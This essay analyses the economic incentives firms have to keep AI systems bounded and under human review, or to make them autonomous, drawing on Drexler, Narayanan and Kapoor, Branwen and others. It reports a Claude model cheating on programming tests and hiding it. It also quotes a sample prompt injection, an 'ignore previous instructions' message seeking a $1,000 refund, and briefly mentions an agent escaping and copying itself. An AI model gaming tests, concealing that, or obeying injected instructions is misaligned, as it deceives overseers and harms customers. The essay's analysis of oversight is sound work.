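# Commercial incentives for safe AI products: why firms prefer bounded outputs to autonomous systems, and whether human oversight will last

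## The choice a firm makes when it deploys AI

Commercial incentives for AI safety are the financial reasons a company has to keep its AI products from doing harm. A failure can lead to a lawsuit or drive away a customer, and a large model costs money for every minute it runs, so the company may prefer a system that does a limited job and then hands the result to a person. But it may not, because people cost money too, and a rival that does without them can charge less. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect market forces to drive the design and deployment of AI systems that act on their own. It therefore matters whether those forces lead firms toward limited or autonomous systems, and whether firms will keep paying for human oversight as the systems improve.

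The decision is usually small and ordinary. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that the wrong item arrived and asks for a refund. The shop could have an AI model recommend a refund and draft a reply, which an employee reads, corrects and sends. It could let the system look up the order, apply the returns policy and prepare the payment, but hold the payment until an employee approves it. Or it could let the system pay the refund and tell the customer, in which case an employee sees the transaction later in a log, if at all.

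Refunds are also the running example in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for companies that build on its models. The guide recommends human oversight for large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", which makes that oversight temporary. A product that Amazon announced in November 2026 can already issue small refunds without a person. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, the system verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item went out, generates a return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the sum exceeds a limit that the company has approved in advance, or if the case needs human judgment. Handoffs cost the shop money, and Amazon also added tools that grade the AI agents and identify those that pass too many cases to humans.

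### Bounded outputs, agents and oversight

A bounded output is a defined result, such as a draft, a diagnosis or a code change, that a system produces with limited time and resources and then hands over. The idea owes much to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It argued that very advanced AI could take the form of a large collection of services and need not be a single mind with aims of its own. In a talk at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, Drexler described such systems as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". A definition on the web forum LessWrong contrasts these systems with a general AI agent that pursues open-ended goals with no time limit.

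An agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools or accounts. Usage varies, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compiles the competing criteria. OpenAI excludes simple chatbots because the model in them does not control the steps of the work. Hadfield and Koh mean systems that carry out complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight. That last condition is awkward here because it makes the lack of supervision part of the definition and leaves no word for a supervised agent. The refund system is an agent under the first definition in both its second and third forms, with or without the employee's approval. It also delivers a bounded result, since the job ends when the customer has the money. Drexler's report allows for this overlap by treating agents as one class of service-providing products.

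Autonomy is how much a system may do before a person must approve, correct or accept its work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that it is a design decision a developer can make separately from the system's ability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their example, the model, tools and request stay the same (the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI), and only the role changes. The operator plans the research and occasionally asks the agent for a summary. The approver supplies a password or signs off on a consequential step. The observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

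Human oversight means a person's real ability to review, stop or reverse what an AI system does. Having a person approve each action may not be enough. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues warn in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* that users who must approve many decisions have to make each one quickly, and that their approval can become a rubber stamp. An employee who clicks through several hundred refunds a day may never stop one, despite having the power to do so. A person can also review a record of the system's actions afterwards, but Shavit and colleagues add that actions reviewed this late should be easier to undo than those that need approval first.

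A safety check is any step, human or automated, that can catch a harmful or wrong output before it takes effect. The employee's approval and the refund limit are both safety checks. OpenAI also describes a layer of automatic filters. In its example, someone sends a message telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to their account. The filters are meant to stop the message before it reaches the part of the system that issues refunds.

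Whether an AI system is bounded is a separate question from whether anyone supervises it. The cosmetics company L'Oréal has an AI agent on its YSL Beauty and Kiehl's websites that answers customers who ask where their order is. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI*, the agent verifies the shopper, pulls the live tracking data and settles the request without a human, using only wording that the company has approved in advance. The agent is therefore tightly bounded but unsupervised. Feng and colleagues give a similar example, a program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unwatched. They also describe the opposite case, in which a highly capable agent with a browser, a file system and the power to run code can still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

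A firm that deploys AI decides how broad a job to give it and how closely a person will supervise it. The commercial reasons for keeping the job narrow are not necessarily reasons for keeping the supervisor. For example, a shop might limit its system to refunds permanently and still let go of the employee who supervises it.

### Who decides and who bears the harm

Several parties stand between the model and the person it affects. The developer trains the model. The provider, which may be the same company as the developer, sells or operates a product built on it. The business customer, here the shop, buys the product and sets the refund limit. An affected third party is anyone harmed by the system without having had a say in it, such as a stranger whose account it debits by mistake.

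Shavit and colleagues use a similar division and describe a hypothetical case in which each party involved could plausibly blame the others. A user who does not live in Japan asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to delegate purchasing at all. The airline could also have insisted that a human confirm the sale. Shavit and colleagues think the right split of responsibility may depend on the product. More of it may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, and more on the app's maker when the same kind of agent is a consumer product.

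The company best placed to add a safety check may have too little incentive to do so, because the harm from leaving it out can fall on another company or on a stranger.

### The firm's calculation

Take whichever firm decides on review, most often the provider or the business customer. Its profit from giving a task to an AI system is what the task is worth, less the cost of doing it, less the cost of checking it, less whatever the remaining errors cost the firm itself:

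*profit = value of the task − running cost − review cost − (chance an error gets through × loss × share of loss borne)*

Running cost is the cost of the computing a trained model uses to do the task. Review cost is the cost of checking the work, mostly in human time. The loss includes all the consequences of an uncaught error. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models offices where people check AI drafts, counts correction time, escalation, harm to customers, legal exposure and audits. The share of loss borne is the fraction of the loss that the firm pays for. The rest is an externality, a cost that the firm's decision imposes on others.

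Review appears in the formula twice. It adds to the review cost, and it lowers the chance that an error gets through. It therefore pays when

*review cost < chance of an error × fraction of errors caught × loss × share of loss borne*

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies what it calls the standard cost-loss model, which weather forecasting researchers were already using by the 1970s. Under this model, a firm should send an answer for review exactly when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss that review prevents. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worth buying when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a version for software that reads invoices and bank statements, which allows for errors that the reviewer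 misses. In this version, review is worthwhile when its cost plus the expected loss that remains after review is less than the expected loss without review.

Neither rule has a term for who bears the loss. That is reasonable if a firm is protecting its own accounts, but much less reasonable if somebody else bears the loss, so the formula includes the share that falls on the firm.

### An invented example

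The numbers in this example are made up to show how the terms interact. A task is worth $100 to the firm and costs $5 to run. The system gets the task wrong 5% of the time, and each error does $2,000 of damage. A review costs $30 and catches 90% of the errors.

Review lowers the expected loss per task from $100 (5% of $2,000) to $10. It costs $30 and prevents $90 of expected loss, so it is worthwhile for a firm that bears the whole loss. Such a firm makes $55 per task with review and loses $5 without it, so if it could not review the work, it would do better not to use the system.

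If the firm bears only a fifth of the loss, it makes $63 per task with review and $75 without. Dropping the reviewer earns it an extra $12 and puts an extra $72 of expected loss on other people. The firm breaks even when it bears a third of the loss, because review costs $30 and prevents $90 of expected loss. A profit-seeking firm therefore keeps the reviewer only if its share is above a third, even though the system and the damage are the same whatever the share.

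Suppose next that the system improves and errors fall to 1%. The expected loss without review is now $20, of which review prevents $18. Even a firm that bears all the harm shouldn't pay $30 for that. Such a firm should stop paying for review once the error rate falls below one in sixty. On these numbers, dropping the reviewer is the right decision for everybody taken together, not negligence, because the review costs more than the harm it would prevent.

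But a firm with a more reliable system will probably give it bigger jobs. If the error rate stays at 1% and the loss per error rises to $20,000, review prevents $180 of expected loss and is again worth its cost to any firm that bears more than a sixth of the loss.

| Error rate | Loss per error | Expected loss that review prevents | Review pays if the firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | $90 | more than a third of the loss |
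| 1% | $2,000 | $18 | (never pays) |
| 1% | $20,000 | $180 | more than a sixth of the loss |

A cheap automated check can make the product safer but also make human review harder to justify. Shavit and colleagues note that using a second copy of a model to monitor everything the first one writes may double the computing cost. In the first row's example, if this second pass costs another $5 and catches half the errors, it prevents $50 of expected loss, so it is worthwhile for any firm that bears more than a tenth of the loss. The human reviewer can then prevent at most $45 of the remaining $50, so the $30 review is worthwhile only for a firm that bears more than two thirds of the loss. The real threshold is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the reviewer still catches 90% of the remaining errors, and the errors a machine misses are likely to be harder to catch.

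The 90% is the least certain number in the example, and a firm can pay the $30 and get much less. Lonkar points out that a reviewer may accept a wrong output or change a correct one for no good reason, and the formula leaves out the second kind of mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a person who skims a code change as making a cost-benefit decision, much as the firm does. On this account, a shallow look is rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful.

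### What the calculation leaves open

Three questions decide how this works out in practice: who pays for failures, what checking costs, and what happens as errors become rarer.

The example took as given the share of the loss that a firm bears. In practice, that share depends on courts, contracts, insurers and whether customers leave, and it can differ for the developer, the provider and the shop. A fuller model would let the firm choose how much to spend on review, rather than only whether to review, but the share would matter in the same way.

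The effort needed to check AI output depends heavily on the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that this effort may limit deployment more than the frequency of errors does. Pulling a figure out of a form is slow but verifying it is quick, so a tool is worth using even if a person checks every output. In work that is mostly judgment, checking an answer takes nearly as much effort as reaching it, so the tool is no longer worth using under full review. Checking also causes more delay when the workload is heavier. In the model in *Queue & AI*, each minute spent on one draft delays all the others in the queue, so reviewers let more drafts through unread as the queue grows.

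As errors become rarer, the formula implies that review stops at a threshold, and there is a little evidence that it can behave that way. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review AI-written drafts with a tool that looked up one line of a company's financial statement at a time. Almost every review checked either all the lines or none, and the switch came near the error rate at which checking stopped being worth the time. At a 5% error rate, where a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it meant an expected loss of 30, 54% of the reviews checked everything. Partial checks would have had some value, but the reviewer hardly ever made them. This was one model on one task, and people may well cut back more gradually. If firms behave the same way, though, human review will stay roughly as it is until errors are rare enough and then stop, rather than decline steadily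 as AI improves.

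## The case that markets favour bounded and supervised AI

The optimistic view is that firms will keep AI bounded and supervised without being forced to, because customers will pay for such systems and managers will trust them with the firm's money. Its two main sources are Drexler's report, which is about what developers have reason to build, and the "AI as normal technology" framework, which is about what organisations have reason to adopt. Both make a better case for bounded systems than for having a person check each result.

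### Services instead of a single agent

Many people who worried about AI in the 2010s expected the search for useful AI to end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the form of a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. They thought such agents might arise almost unavoidably once AI could improve AI, or might be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. Drexler thought the second reason, a claim about incentives, was wrong. He wrote that "practical incentives for developing AGI agents appear surprisingly weak."

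Drexler's argument starts from buyers, who want a car driven, a patient cared for or a spacecraft designed, and who care about the quality, reliability and price of the result. No single service needs every ability. A company that wants to keep offering new services needs a general way to develop them, but it can use AI tools for research and development without combining every ability in one agent. Any technology that could build an all-purpose agent could build the services more easily. Drexler conceded that scientific curiosity would lead some people to build AGI agents anyway, but argued that economic and military competition "do not in themselves call for such agents".

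His main example of a bounded service is translation. The system takes in a text, produces a translation, and the task ends. The system could know far more psychology, history or chemistry than any person, and this would improve the translation, but its task would still be to translate.

Cost pressure should keep AI systems bounded. Computing spent on anything other than the task is waste, so developers who optimise a system for speed and economy also remove whatever the task doesn't need. Drexler jokes that well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This links running cost to safety, but only if somebody has already bounded the task. If a customer asks for a system that runs a whole business, the same pressure makes that system more efficient without narrowing its task.

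Even the agents in this model need not learn alone. The maker of a self-driving car pools the experience of the whole fleet, retrains the software centrally and tests the new version before releasing it. If a machine needs human advice whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation, supervising one machine may be too expensive, but supervising a large fleet may cost little per machine. As an invented example, if there are 1,000 unfamiliar situations and each takes a person ten minutes to sort out, a machine learning by itself would need 167 hours of advice. If 10,000 machines share what they learn, they need only one minute of advice each. The cost per machine of this kind of oversight therefore falls as the product sells, at least where the same situations recur and one piece of advice settles each of them.

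Buyers benefit too when a system consists of separate components, because engineers can test each one, reuse those that work and find the one that failed. They can also have an independent system criticise a proposal, as is common when developing other complex products.

### Oversight as part of the product

Drexler's strongest claim about supervision is that human oversight "is not an impediment, but a source of value". He illustrated it with engineering design. A client explains what they want, and the system turns this into a specification, generates and simulates candidate designs, and presents the ones that pass. The system gets the specification right by asking the client, so a firm that cut the client out to save time would get a worse design.

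AI systems need not consult people constantly. Drexler imagined systems with a model of what people tend to approve of and object to, built from sources such as news, law and fiction. A system would consult a person when it predicted that people would care about a choice but was unsure what they would want. He also distinguished taking part in a process from setting its aims and from monitoring it. Only taking part slows the process down, so basic AI research could run very fast while people directed and watched it from outside. He thought applications would need closer human guidance because they affect people directly.

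Drexler accepted that machines would make some decisions, as in missile guidance and financial trading, where waiting for a human means losing. He expected strategy to differ because the stakes are higher and there is more time. He argued that "if AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options", and a person can choose among them. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to plan and revise, yet it provides for a very fast response. Handing over higher-level decisions would carry more risk and bring less benefit, so he expected senior people to keep their authority.

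Most decisions in a case like the online shop's are tactical in this sense, because refunds are small, quick and numerous. Drexler's argument gives us good reason to expect that managers will keep setting the refund policy, but very little reason to expect that an employee will keep approving each payment.

### When a person is too slow

High-frequency trading shows what oversight can remain when people cannot approve each trade. They are far too slow to approve trades that depend on opportunities lasting microseconds. A firm might respond by telling a capable AI to make as much money as it can over the coming years, but that AI would be the kind of open-ended agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

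A safer design would usually earn about as much. The firm does all the learning and settles the strategy before deployment, when people have time to examine both. The deployed system only reacts to patterns in numbers and does not improve itself while it trades. Its objective can be as narrow as choosing the next number to output. A separate process, which does not have to run in microseconds, produces the next version. The system is therefore bounded even though nobody approves its actions, and people exercise judgment before deployment and between versions.

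The firm has a selfish reason to prefer this design. An AI told only to find a source of profit might not distinguish a strategy whose failure would do limited damage from one that pays well for years and then collapses, as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and Bernard Madoff's fraud both did. An experienced investor would want to examine the strategy before using it.

Bounds on one system do not control what happens when many such systems interact. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. New circuit breakers followed, which halt trading when prices move too far. No trading firm could have provided this market-wide check by bounding its own software.

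Advocates of the Bounded AI proposal want to make such limits a general design standard. Systems would be very capable in one field, too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe, and easy to interrupt in time. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, already fits this description. A model for drug research could also do without the knowledge of politics and society that would help it manipulate people. The standard is harder to meet where the useful ability is itself dangerous, as it may be in medical research or software for life-critical systems.

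These advocates favour the same designs as Drexler but trust the market much less. They expect the leading developers, if left alone, to add only as much safety as short-term profit requires. They hope developers will change their aims once somebody shows that a bounded alternative is nearly as profitable.

### AI as normal technology

The more recent version of the optimistic view comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), whose *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated a framework they had introduced earlier that year. A "normal" technology can still have large effects, and Narayanan (2026), in the machine learning conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. The framework is about how such a technology spreads. A new method has to become a product, and then organisations have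 to change how they work to use it, which takes much longer. Factory owners got little from electric power for decades, until they redesigned their factories around it.

Errors are a large part of the delay. A system can do well on a test and still fail too often to be useful, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between capability and reliability. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a maker of hospital software, looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to provide. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a February 2026 paper they wrote with Stephan Rabanser that tries to measure the gap for AI agents.

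Organisations that bear the consequences of such errors adopt new methods slowly. The two researchers compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. The researchers attribute this mainly to safety, because a complex model is harder to test for every situation in which it may be used. Regulation also causes some of the delay, so the slow adoption is only partly evidence of how the market would behave without it.

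On this account, people give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of something important. The example is a reply to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them.

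The framework's originators regard having a person approve every action as an extreme form of oversight that loses most of the benefit of automation, so that either the approver approves actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They instead expect firms to borrow methods from other kinds of engineering, including periodic audits, access limited to what the job requires, reversible actions, and automatic stops when something passes a set threshold. At the online shop, the system might see only the orders it is handling and halt when the day's refunds pass a certain total, while an employee audits a sample each week.

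Work of this kind would make up a growing share of human jobs. This has already happened in manufacturing, where people once did most of the work by hand and now spend much of their time monitoring machines and dealing with faults. Specifying what an AI system should do would also take more effort than people expect, as it does in outsourced software projects. Other duties would remain after AI takes over part of a job. A truck driver, for example, also inspects the vehicle, secures the freight and deals with customers, all of which will be harder to automate than highway driving.

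The two expect market forces to be the main cause of this change, with regulation in support. Poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using in a business. Firms would always be tempted to let a system carry out larger tasks from end to end, but this would make it harder to see what the system was doing, and the added risk would hold them back. In effect, they predict that the expected cost of errors to the firm itself will stay high enough to justify paying for control.

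### Evidence from programming, and a change of emphasis

Software is the obvious place to test the prediction, because AI is very good at it and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe knowledge work as a sandwich, with execution between deciding what to do and delivering the result. AI compresses the execution, but they argue that the outer layers "resist automation in a way that will not be overcome by capability improvements alone".

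In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview by Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, Narayanan says each layer is roughly a third of the work. Delivery includes verifying the code, integrating it into the customer's systems, maintaining it and being accountable for it. AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before, and the outer layers have expanded to fill the time saved. Mounk objected that companies may need an accountable human only because of how they are organised today, and that a company built around AI from the start might not. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with his critics.

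The employment figures are good evidence against the prediction that programmers would become obsolete as soon as AI could write code. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because an engineer still counts as employed if they only skim changes before accepting them, or if they decide what to build next and leave the checking to another model.

In the keynote, Narayanan also set a clearer limit on the framework, defending it as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously, though he did not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also warned AI researchers that the political backlash would grow if they accepted the loss of their work to AI and set no clear boundaries. His warning is both advice and a forecast, much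 as Drexler described his services model as partly a prescription, and both views are more plausible if people act on them.

Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that too much AI research aims to replace workers and too little to make them more capable. They blame this partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science. Their argument seems to conflict with the simple view that markets preserve human control. The two positions can be reconciled, because a laboratory that hopes to automate all work faces different incentives from a hospital that must deal with a tool's mistakes. But then the outcome depends on which has more influence over the products people use.

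### What has to hold

The optimistic view assumes that firms can see failures. They would notice a robot stealing paperclips on its first errand, but Epic's tool looked fine until hospitals used it. A system that behaved well in small jobs and badly in large ones would pass every stage of the trust-building process. Narayanan and his co-author treat such deception as an engineering problem and point out that better AI also helps developers detect it. They are less confident about harm that is hard to trace. When a vehicle crashes, people can usually tell whether the product was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds have done, and the two concede that market forces arguably failed to align those companies' revenues with the public's interest.

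Customers may even reward harmful advice. Drexler warned that if AI developers compete on demand for their systems' advice, the incentives are perverse, because "advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful". A company that sells such advice sees its sales rise, so its accounts give it no reason to add a check.

Human review must also remain affordable and useful. Pooled experience and selective requests for advice would make it cheaper, but they would not help if the reviewer had nothing left to add. For about a decade, a person working with a chess program could play better than the program alone. Then the programs improved, and the person's input mostly made the play worse. Chess suits machines unusually well because it has clear rules and an undisputed winner. Strategic business decisions may never resemble it, but many routine tasks might.

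The remaining assumption is that failures cost the responsible firm money. The normal-technology framework makes explicit exceptions to this. It excludes military AI, and it allows for arms races among companies, in which firms push the costs of poor safety onto others and customers cannot judge which product is safer. Such races have happened in many industries, and the proposed remedy is regulation that makes the firms pay. A company might also be too large for the market to discipline in time. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data, driving the company out of business later would not undo the harm. Even an obscure firm could cause a catastrophe, for example if its agent escaped and copied itself. The framework's originators consider this scenario speculative and would rely mainly on defences outside the AI system, such as better cybersecurity.

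Drexler had a similar reservation about his own model. He expected somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He also expected advanced AI services to make the job easier, but hoped the same services would by then have made the world better able to defend itself. That defence would protect people who had no part in deciding to build the agent, so the builder's customers would have little reason to pay for it.

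## The case that markets favour autonomous AI

Other writers expect competition to remove the human supervisor, whatever firms prefer. The best-known statement of this view is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern Branwen. It responds to a proposal to get the benefits of very capable AI safely by building only "tool AIs", which provide information and leave every action to a person.

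Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea, used Google Maps as his example. The software scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. On his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. The online shop's system is a tool if it only recommends refunds, and becomes an agent once it pays them itself. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky thought that even a very advanced AI could stop after the first.

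Branwen makes two independent arguments, an economic one about the cost of keeping a person in the process and a technical one about how AI systems become capable.

### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. Suppose the shop's system takes a minute to prepare a refund and an employee takes another minute to approve it. Removing the employee would double the speed. If the system needed only six seconds, the employee would account for nearly all of the time, and removing them would make the process eleven times as fast. So the gain from removing the person grows as the AI improves. Branwen thinks this gain may justify replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many ways but has one important advantage, such as speed or cost.

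High-frequency trading is his clearest case. A firm could not stay profitable with many people in its trading loop, so he was not surprised that losses at the trading firm Knight Capital mounted before anyone could intervene. The argument is weaker for refunds, because a shop can have several employees approve them in parallel and a customer may not mind waiting a few hours. The employees' wages are already counted in the cost of review. Delay matters most when an opportunity is brief or when each step has to wait for the one before, as it does for an agent that needs several hundred steps to finish a piece of software.

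Branwen adds that people get worse at checking. Drivers who follow GPS directions stop learning the roads, and eventually a supervisor may introduce more mistakes than they correct. The US Air Force also struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the workload was leading them to approve decisions without properly checking them. He also notes that human error now causes most airline accidents, and concludes that it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer. Accident records can't settle the question because they leave out the crashes that pilots prevented. Similarly, a firm that counts only its reviewers' mistakes couldn't tell whether their reviews make its product safer.

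He also thinks customers prefer autonomous systems. When travelling, he writes, "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving", rather than to get good advice about a route. YouTube once replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that chose recommendations for their later effects. The project's lead author called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. But YouTube gained by giving the software a broader objective, since nobody had been approving each recommendation under the old system either. The example is therefore evidence against bounded systems more than against supervised ones.

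Branwen allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of a whole fleet of agents failing at once may slow or stop their adoption. He expects firms to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", but he says little about how often that would be the case.

Developers have since tried to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to demand from users and excitement among investors. Its evidence is mainly announcements from 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to them. These announcements show what companies expected to sell, but sales of consumer agents are a better test of what people want.

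The supplement also claims that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not anyone asks for that. Anthropic did not want its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model to cheat on programming tests, for example, but the model sometimes did, and users reported that it hid the cheating. If the claim is right, firms that prefer AI that simply follows instructions may not be able to buy it.

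### Acting as a way of learning

Branwen's technical argument is that a system that can choose actions will also be better at the work of a tool. An agent can always confine itself to answering questions, so it should at least match any tool and do better wherever acting helps. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to act.

He uses "action" very broadly, to include choosing which parts of a document to concentrate on, how long to work on a question, when to consult a database, and what to learn from. Suppose a learner has to find, to within a thousandth, the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes. With random examples, it needs roughly a thousand. If it can choose its examples, it needs only about ten, because it can start at the midpoint and then ask each time about the middle of whichever half contains the change.

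Some skills are almost impossible to learn by watching. A collection of random robot arm movements would contain hardly any successful grips, so a system that studied it would have almost nothing to imitate. An agent can instead try its best guess, see what happens and adjust. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional standard by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Go programs trained only on human games can also respond badly to strategies so poor that no person would use them. A tool that is dependable in routine use can therefore fail in unfamiliar situations.

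For some years, the main progress in AI went against this argument. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. OpenAI got from GPT-1 to GPT-4 largely by doing a million times more pre-training. Pre-training is learning by watching, and it produced far more general ability than AlphaGo's methods had.

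Then developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a reward. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. The o3 model could use tools while it reasoned. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* describes how it worked out where a photograph was taken by zooming in, running calculations and reasoning further, although nobody had explicitly trained it to do so. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, was working mostly on reinforcement learning by February 2026. Branwen had called the method a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to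 control something complex. Developers now use it in roughly the second way, on models that have already been pre-trained.

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning teaches a model. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found that it changed the model's choice of word or symbol at only 1–3% of positions, and that the new choice was always among the original model's top five. They matched its results on mathematics problems at about a thousandth of the training cost. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the model could solve all of them without it when given 64 attempts at each. But *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a version of the method in which a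 teacher helps with the hardest problems raised success even when the model had 256 attempts, which suggests that the model gained some new ability.

The distinction matters less for a business than for a theory of learning. A model that is right the first time is a much better product than one that is right once in 64 attempts, because somebody has to find the correct answer among the 64.

Later development therefore supports much of the technical argument, but it supports the economic one less than Branwen supposed. A model can choose what to read, how long to think and which calculations to run, and still give a doctor its diagnosis to check. Most of the actions that made models more capable happen before there is any output to review, so they give a hospital no reason to skip the doctor's check. The argument does apply to supervision where a system can learn only from real consequences,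 as a refund agent might if the shop wanted it to discover which decisions keep customers.

### Ngo's objection to separate services

Drexler's services model depends on a collection of bounded systems doing as well as one general system. Richard Ngo doubted that it could in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), arguing that powerful services would be hard to make safe and weak ones would be hard to combine well enough to compete.

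Ngo's main reason was that complex work often doesn't divide into separate tasks. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and another write the essay. An AI system might still contain modules, but he thought requiring people to specify or even understand them would be "very uncompetitive" with letting the system learn its own structure. People don't know what the best structure is, and systems that learned a whole task at once were already beating systems that engineers had divided into parts.

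He also expected different services to need many of the same abilities, which would make it cheaper to combine them. That prediction has held up well. A single language model now translates, writes code and answers customers, and companies adapt it to each job instead of building separate systems. But Drexler's bounds apply to the task, not to the system's knowledge, so a shop can still use a very general model only to handle refunds.

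Ngo also saw no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it. He expected the services would then merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than others, but they differed over how likely it was. Ngo's argument assumes that an executive's only function is to make better decisions, but a board may also want somebody to hold responsible.

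### When the person becomes the weak point

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, is sympathetic to Drexler but sees chess as evidence that supervised services are a stopgap. Teams of people and computers began playing competitively in 1998. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were often not grandmasters let several programs suggest moves and contributed a great deal by choosing among them. According to Branwen, by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

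The advantage of human-computer teams over computers alone may never have been large. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later, stronger program to grade games from 2005 to 2008. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger program's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than that of computers playing alone. A program now makes even the choice between rival programs, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

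Branwen estimated that human-computer teams had lasted "barely a decade" in chess and at most a year in Go, in a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted as *Gwern about centaurs*. A reader objected that nobody should generalise from games with fixed options and complete information. Branwen replied that the optimists had generalised from chess while the results supported their view. This is a fair complaint about the optimists, but it doesn't show that results from chess apply to work such as running a hospital.

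Experiments on other tasks partly support the pessimists. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In studies that also tested the AI alone, they did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this comparison was exploratory. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who tried to detect lies with help from a model that was right 90% of the time were themselves right 76% of the time. They would have done better by always accepting its answers.

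These studies measure average performance, but a firm may keep a reviewer to catch expensive mistakes. An employee who wrongly rejects ten refunds of $20 and stops one mistaken payment of $10,000 makes the process less accurate but saves the firm money. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that simply combining human and AI judgments added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, although the people were right and the AI was wrong in 8.9% of cases. A firm that could identify those cases, or the expensive ones among them, would still benefit from human review.

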